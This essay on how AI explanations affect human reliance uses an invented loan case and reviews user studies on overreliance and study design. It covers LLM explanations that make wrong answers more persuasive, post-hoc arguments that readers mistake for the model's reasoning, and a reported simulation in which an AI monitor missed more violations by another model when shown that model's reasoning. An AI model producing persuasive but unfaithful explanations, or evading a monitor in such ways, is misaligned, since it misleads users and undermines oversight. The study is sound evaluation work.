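Some people think a well-tested system needs no explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments that work before anyone understands why, and that requiring explanations could mean giving up accuracy that benefits patients. His argument is strong when everyone wants the same outcome and can measure it. For example, a patient who wants the right diagnosis has good reason to prefer a more accurate system to one that gives more explanation.

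Even in mathematics, people sometimes want more than correctness. Mathematicians believe OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians can still rewrite the proof and learn from it later, because a theorem remains true however someone found it.

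The baker has a different complaint. The lender judged her by her neighbours instead of her business, and she can reasonably object to that even if she would have defaulted and the refusal was right. The model rejected her application because of her postal code. The arithmetic in her letter is correct, its citations hold up, and the model has a good record and passed an audit for ethnicity, but all these checks concern the output, which would have been the same if the model had used the earnings ratio.

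Where the law or fairness entitles a loan applicant to the reasons for a decision, the lender cannot offer an accuracy rate instead. It can use a model whose rules anyone can read, or have a loan officer decide the case from the applicant's accounts and give her own reasons. The officer should decide before seeing the model's recommendation. Otherwise, she may only be finding respectable reasons for a refusal that the model recommended because of the applicant's postal code.

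## Presenting explanations and measuring their effect on users

A loan officer who decides the bakery's case before seeing the model's recommendation still has to choose what to do when the two disagree, and what the lender shows her at that point can change her mind. Suppose the screen reads "Earnings cover debt payments only 1.1 times, below the guideline of 1.25." Suppose also that the lender's credit managers agree to add the $8,000 flood bill back to earnings, which raises the ratio to 1.3. The refusal is then a mistake, although both figures in the sentence are accurate. An officer who had decided to approve the loan might read the sentence and change a right decision to a wrong one. (All loan figures here are again invented.)

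Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. To find out whether an explanation causes overreliance, the lender has to compare the decisions of people who see the explanation with those of people who don't.

### The same explanation can help or harm

Suppose the lender runs this comparison and finds that its explanations make officers more willing to accept recommendations of both kinds:

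| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officers accept | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations that officers accept | 40% | 60% |

The model can recommend only "approve" or "decline", so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The share of right decisions is therefore

joint accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

where a is the share of recommendations that are right, R is the share of right recommendations that officers accept, and W is the share of wrong ones that they accept. If the system is right 80% of the time, the explanation improves decisions:

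- without it, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76%
- with it, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%

If the system is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation makes them worse:

- without it, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72%
- with it, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

The gain on right recommendations is 0.10 × a and the loss on wrong ones is 0.20 × (1 − a). These are equal when a is two-thirds, so the explanation does harm when the system is right less than two-thirds of the time. A lender could test its explanations on established shops, find a benefit, and then do harm by using them for young firms, where the model makes more mistakes.

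Even the rise to 80% is a modest success, because an officer who accepted every recommendation without reading the file would also be right 80% of the time. With the explanation, officers accept 12 wrong recommendations per 100 files instead of 8, and reject 8 right ones instead of 16. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs the lender more than twice as much as rejecting a right one, showing the explanation loses the lender money despite the higher accuracy.

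The formula works only when there are two possible decisions. If officers can also approve a loan with conditions, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation to refuse the loan may still choose the wrong alternative. The lender therefore has to record her final decision as well as whether she accepted the recommendation.

### Designing a study that can detect harm

To detect overreliance, a study needs to include some wrong recommendations and measure more than whether people liked the explanation. If it compares several explanations, it also needs a group that sees only the recommendation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) meets all three requirements.

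The participants were high-school graduates recruited online, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Such people know enough to follow an explanation, but most can't solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. They earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to read carefully. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so differences between groups on those problems could not come from one group having easier questions.

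There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

Participants should not be able to simply solve the task, because those who can may ignore the explanation. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they could solve each problem before showing them the answer. Without an explanation, participants judged 80% of the answers correctly when they said they already knew the solution, and 47% when they thought they might solve the problem given time. A study made up mostly of problems whose solutions participants already knew would measure their knowledge and reveal little about the explanations.

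The lender should copy most of this design but test its own officers, because they can check a file and the lender needs to know whether an explanation leads them to check it or skip checking. The officers should have their usual five minutes per file. The test should use cases that credit managers have already decided together and that nobody could judge at a glance. Some of the wrong recommendations should come with true reasons, as in the bakery's case.

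Making half of the recommendations wrong gives the lender more data about overreliance than real files would. The lender can then put the measured acceptance rates into the formula with the system's real accuracy. The result is approximate, though, because officers who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

The number of judgements needed depends on how small an effect the lender wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in W from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

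n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements of wrong recommendations. A rise from 40% to 60% requires 94, and a rise from 40% to 50% requires 384. Judgements by the same officer are not independent, since some officers accept almost everything. If each officer judges ten wrong recommendations and the correlation between her judgements is 0.1, the lender has to multiply the number by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. It would then need 73 officers in each group to detect the smaller rise.

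Few lenders have that many. Alternatively, every officer can use every version of the screen, on different files and in random order, so that each officer is compared with herself. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 85 doctors and medical students. The researchers told participants that each type of explanation came from a different AI model, to keep their opinion of one type from affecting their opinion of the next.

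The lender can also ask officers how much they trust the system, but it should treat the answers as a separate result. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about a text. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally did worse. The AI was wrong half the time, so distrust helped on this task, and the relationship might weaken or reverse with a more accurate system. Still, a designer who chose the explanation with the highest trust ratings would have chosen badly here. Participants performed best with the highlighting method that was rated lowest for helpfulness and trust, although the differences in performance between groups were not significant.

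### What people do with explanations

Palod and colleagues report these acceptance rates:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and the argument for the answer raised that rate by less than four percentage points. The clearer effect is that both made people accept more right answers.

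Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. For the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with arguments on both sides, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7, even if we treat all the judgements as independent. The result is a good reason to test two-sided explanations, but it doesn't show that they work.

Palod and colleagues' main measure, false trust, is also easy to misread. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, and 41.9% for people who saw the full reasoning. The measure fell because people accepted more right answers, not because they caught more wrong ones. A lender should therefore report R and W separately.

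Larger studies give firmer evidence that an explanation can make a wrong output more persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, and others also saw a reason for it.

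For news headlines, a wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations that did not logically support the label were less persuasive, but this gives the lender little protection, because the sentence about the bakery's ratio is logical.

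Danry and colleagues also found that explanations for wrong labels changed people's beliefs more than explanations for correct ones. This may be partly because someone who already doubts a false headline has less room to become more doubtful when the AI agrees. The explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, and the researchers selected the better ones, so the effects may be larger or smaller with current systems.

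Kayser and colleagues had people with relevant training read chest X-rays with the help of an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. The AI gave no explanation, a written one, a heat map over the image, or both. Averaged over all images, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants given written explanations were about 6 percentage points less accurate than those given heat maps, and 7 points less accurate than those given both.

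Compared with no explanation, written explanations did the clearest harm when they were mostly accurate but the AI's suggestion was wrong, making people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. The flood-damaged bakery is such a case because the refusal is wrong but the ratio of 1.1 follows from the accounts. A lender that removes factual errors from its explanations could therefore make the remaining wrong recommendations harder to catch.

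Participants nevertheless preferred the written explanations, on average ranking them first and heat maps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although both were equally accurate.

Readers don't seem able to spot unfaithful explanations. In a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 decisions by a program that classified hate speech. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of it, and their trust was nearly the same whether the program was right or wrong. Adding SHAP scores made the explanations seem slightly more faithful but didn't help people tell which ones actually were.

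The thesis had only eight participants, and its measure of faithfulness is questionable. That measure compared the explanations with words that human annotators had marked as reasons, which may not be the words that influenced the program. The trust ratings don't depend on that comparison, so they are the more useful result.

Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports a similar problem with an automated reviewer. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records containing violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of these records when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records this covered.

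### Explanations that make checking easier

Other experiments found that explanations can reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that suggested which exit to take. Some people also saw a highlighted path to that exit. On hard mazes, those people accepted fewer wrong suggestions, because checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. On easy mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, the path did not have this effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that an explanation helps when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

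Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation, and that most explanations don't allow this. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's point that a feature's score may show that the feature was relevant but typically gives the reader no way to check the recommendation.

This account fits most of the results above. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not verify the answers, so their study could not show how much an explanation helps someone who can. In the X-ray study, the heat map gave doctors more to check than a fluent sentence did, because it showed them where to look and they could then see whether anything was there.

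An explanation that is quick to check helps a loan officer only if the check could reveal a mistake. When an AI picks the wrong exit from a maze, the error is visible in the path. The sentence about the bakery's ratio is also quick to check, but the check succeeds because the error is in what the sentence leaves out. An officer who divides $44,000 by $40,000 and gets 1.1 may become more confident in a wrong refusal.

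Giving people the underlying evidence is one way to do this. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages from a search. People who read the explanations checked factual claims faster and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments on both sides reduced this overreliance but did not significantly outperform the passages. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

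*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a user study of evidence and explanations in fact-checking. The lender could run a similar comparison by giving one group of officers page references, another the written reasons, and a third both.

### Choosing what to put on the screen

Putting checkable facts first is better supported by evidence than any other display choice, though little of that evidence comes from lending. The officer should see the accounts and the credit report, with a page number for each figure, before she reads an argument about them. The list of facts has to follow a fixed format that includes entries such as one-off costs, because a model that chooses which facts to show can leave out the flood bill.

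An explanation that argues for an answer should be labelled as an argument. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not be accounts of how R1 reached its answer. This shows that readers mistake arguments for accounts of a decision. None of these experiments tested whether a label corrects the mistake, and officers may stop noticing a label that appears on every file.

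Whether to show the case against the recommendation depends on how accurate the system is. In Palod and colleagues' study, arguments on both sides led people to reject more wrong answers than one-sided arguments did, but also more right ones. If the acceptance rates stayed the same for a system that is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy would be 65% with both sides and 68% with one side. One-sided arguments give higher joint accuracy whenever the system is right more than about 64% of the time. The acceptance rates are uncertain, and people might accept more answers from a system they knew to be good. We would still show a loan officer both sides, because she can look up the facts in each argument, and because the lender may lose much more from accepting a mistake than from overriding a correct recommendation. A lender that cares only about the number of right decisions might reasonably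 show one side.

The lender can use past cases to measure how reliable the model is. The officer can then judge how much attention a file deserves, but not what is wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, found that showing confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but did not improve their decisions. Among files where the model is right 70% of the time, the score is the same for right and wrong recommendations.

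Some direct evidence supports asking for the officer's judgement first. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which researchers limited people's access to the AI's recommendation to make them think for themselves. This significantly reduced overreliance, but people found it more demanding. Asking first is not enough on its own, however. Participants in Danry and colleagues' own study also gave a rating before they saw the AI's label, and wrong explanations still swayed many of them. People may also rely on the system too little. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which measures against overreliance did not make people better at relying on the system when they should.

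The lender should record the officer's decision both before and after she reads the system's recommendation. If she first approves the bakery's loan and then declines it, the lender can see that the system changed her mind. Over many settled cases, the lender can count how often such changes corrected a mistake and how often they introduced one. These counts are more informative than the acceptance rate, which also includes cases where she agreed with the system from the start.

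Finally, the lender can choose not to show officers an explanation. Pafla and colleagues cite a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds, and no significant benefit from explanations over AI assistance alone. Explanations also take time to read. In the X-ray study, people took 36 seconds per image without an explanation and 43 seconds with a written one. If an officer already has the facts and their page numbers, a paragraph of reasons has to improve her decisions enough to justify the extra time. This option suits only the officer's screen, because an applicant may have a legal right to reasons.

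### The loan explanation, rewritten

Applied to the bakery, these choices replace the single sentence about the ratio with two screens. The officer sees the first before the system reveals its recommendation:

| What the file contains | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Earnings after costs: $44,000 | Accounts, page 3 |
| Debt payments with the new loan: $40,000 | Repayment schedule, page 1 |
| Ratio: 44,000 ÷ 40,000 = 1.1 (guideline: at least 1.25) | Lending guideline, page 2 |
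| One-off costs included in the accounts: $8,000 for flood repairs | Accounts, page 5 |
| Late payments: one, in March | Credit report, page 4 |
| Time trading: six years | Business registration, page 1 |

She then records whether she would approve or decline the loan. Only after that does the second screen appear:

> The system recommends declining this application. It was right in 140 of 200 past cases where it was about this confident. An argument for declining is that earnings cover debt payments 1.1 times, which is below the guideline, and that the firm has made one late payment. An argument for approving is that the guideline allows you to add back the $8,000 for flood repairs, which raises the ratio to 1.3, and that the firm has traded for six years. A language model wrote these arguments, and they may not show why the system made its recommendation.

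The officer still sees the original sentence, now along with the fact that could overturn it. She can open page 5 of the accounts and decide whether the flood was a one-off. Neither screen would show that the model had relied on the postal code, so the lender still needs its paired tests.

The letter to the baker can't use the same wording, because a paragraph labelled as only an argument would not give her the reasons that produced the decision. If the officer decided the case herself, the letter should give the officer's reasons. Otherwise, it should make only claims that the lender has tested.

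Before adopting the new screens, the lender should test them against both the old sentence and the bare recommendation. It should decide in advance how large a rise in accepted mistakes would make it drop them, and how much extra time per file it will allow. It should also repeat the test after a few months of use, because an officer who has seen the second screen 500 times may no longer read the argument for approving. Kayser and colleagues note that their study did not track how people's use of explanations changes over time.
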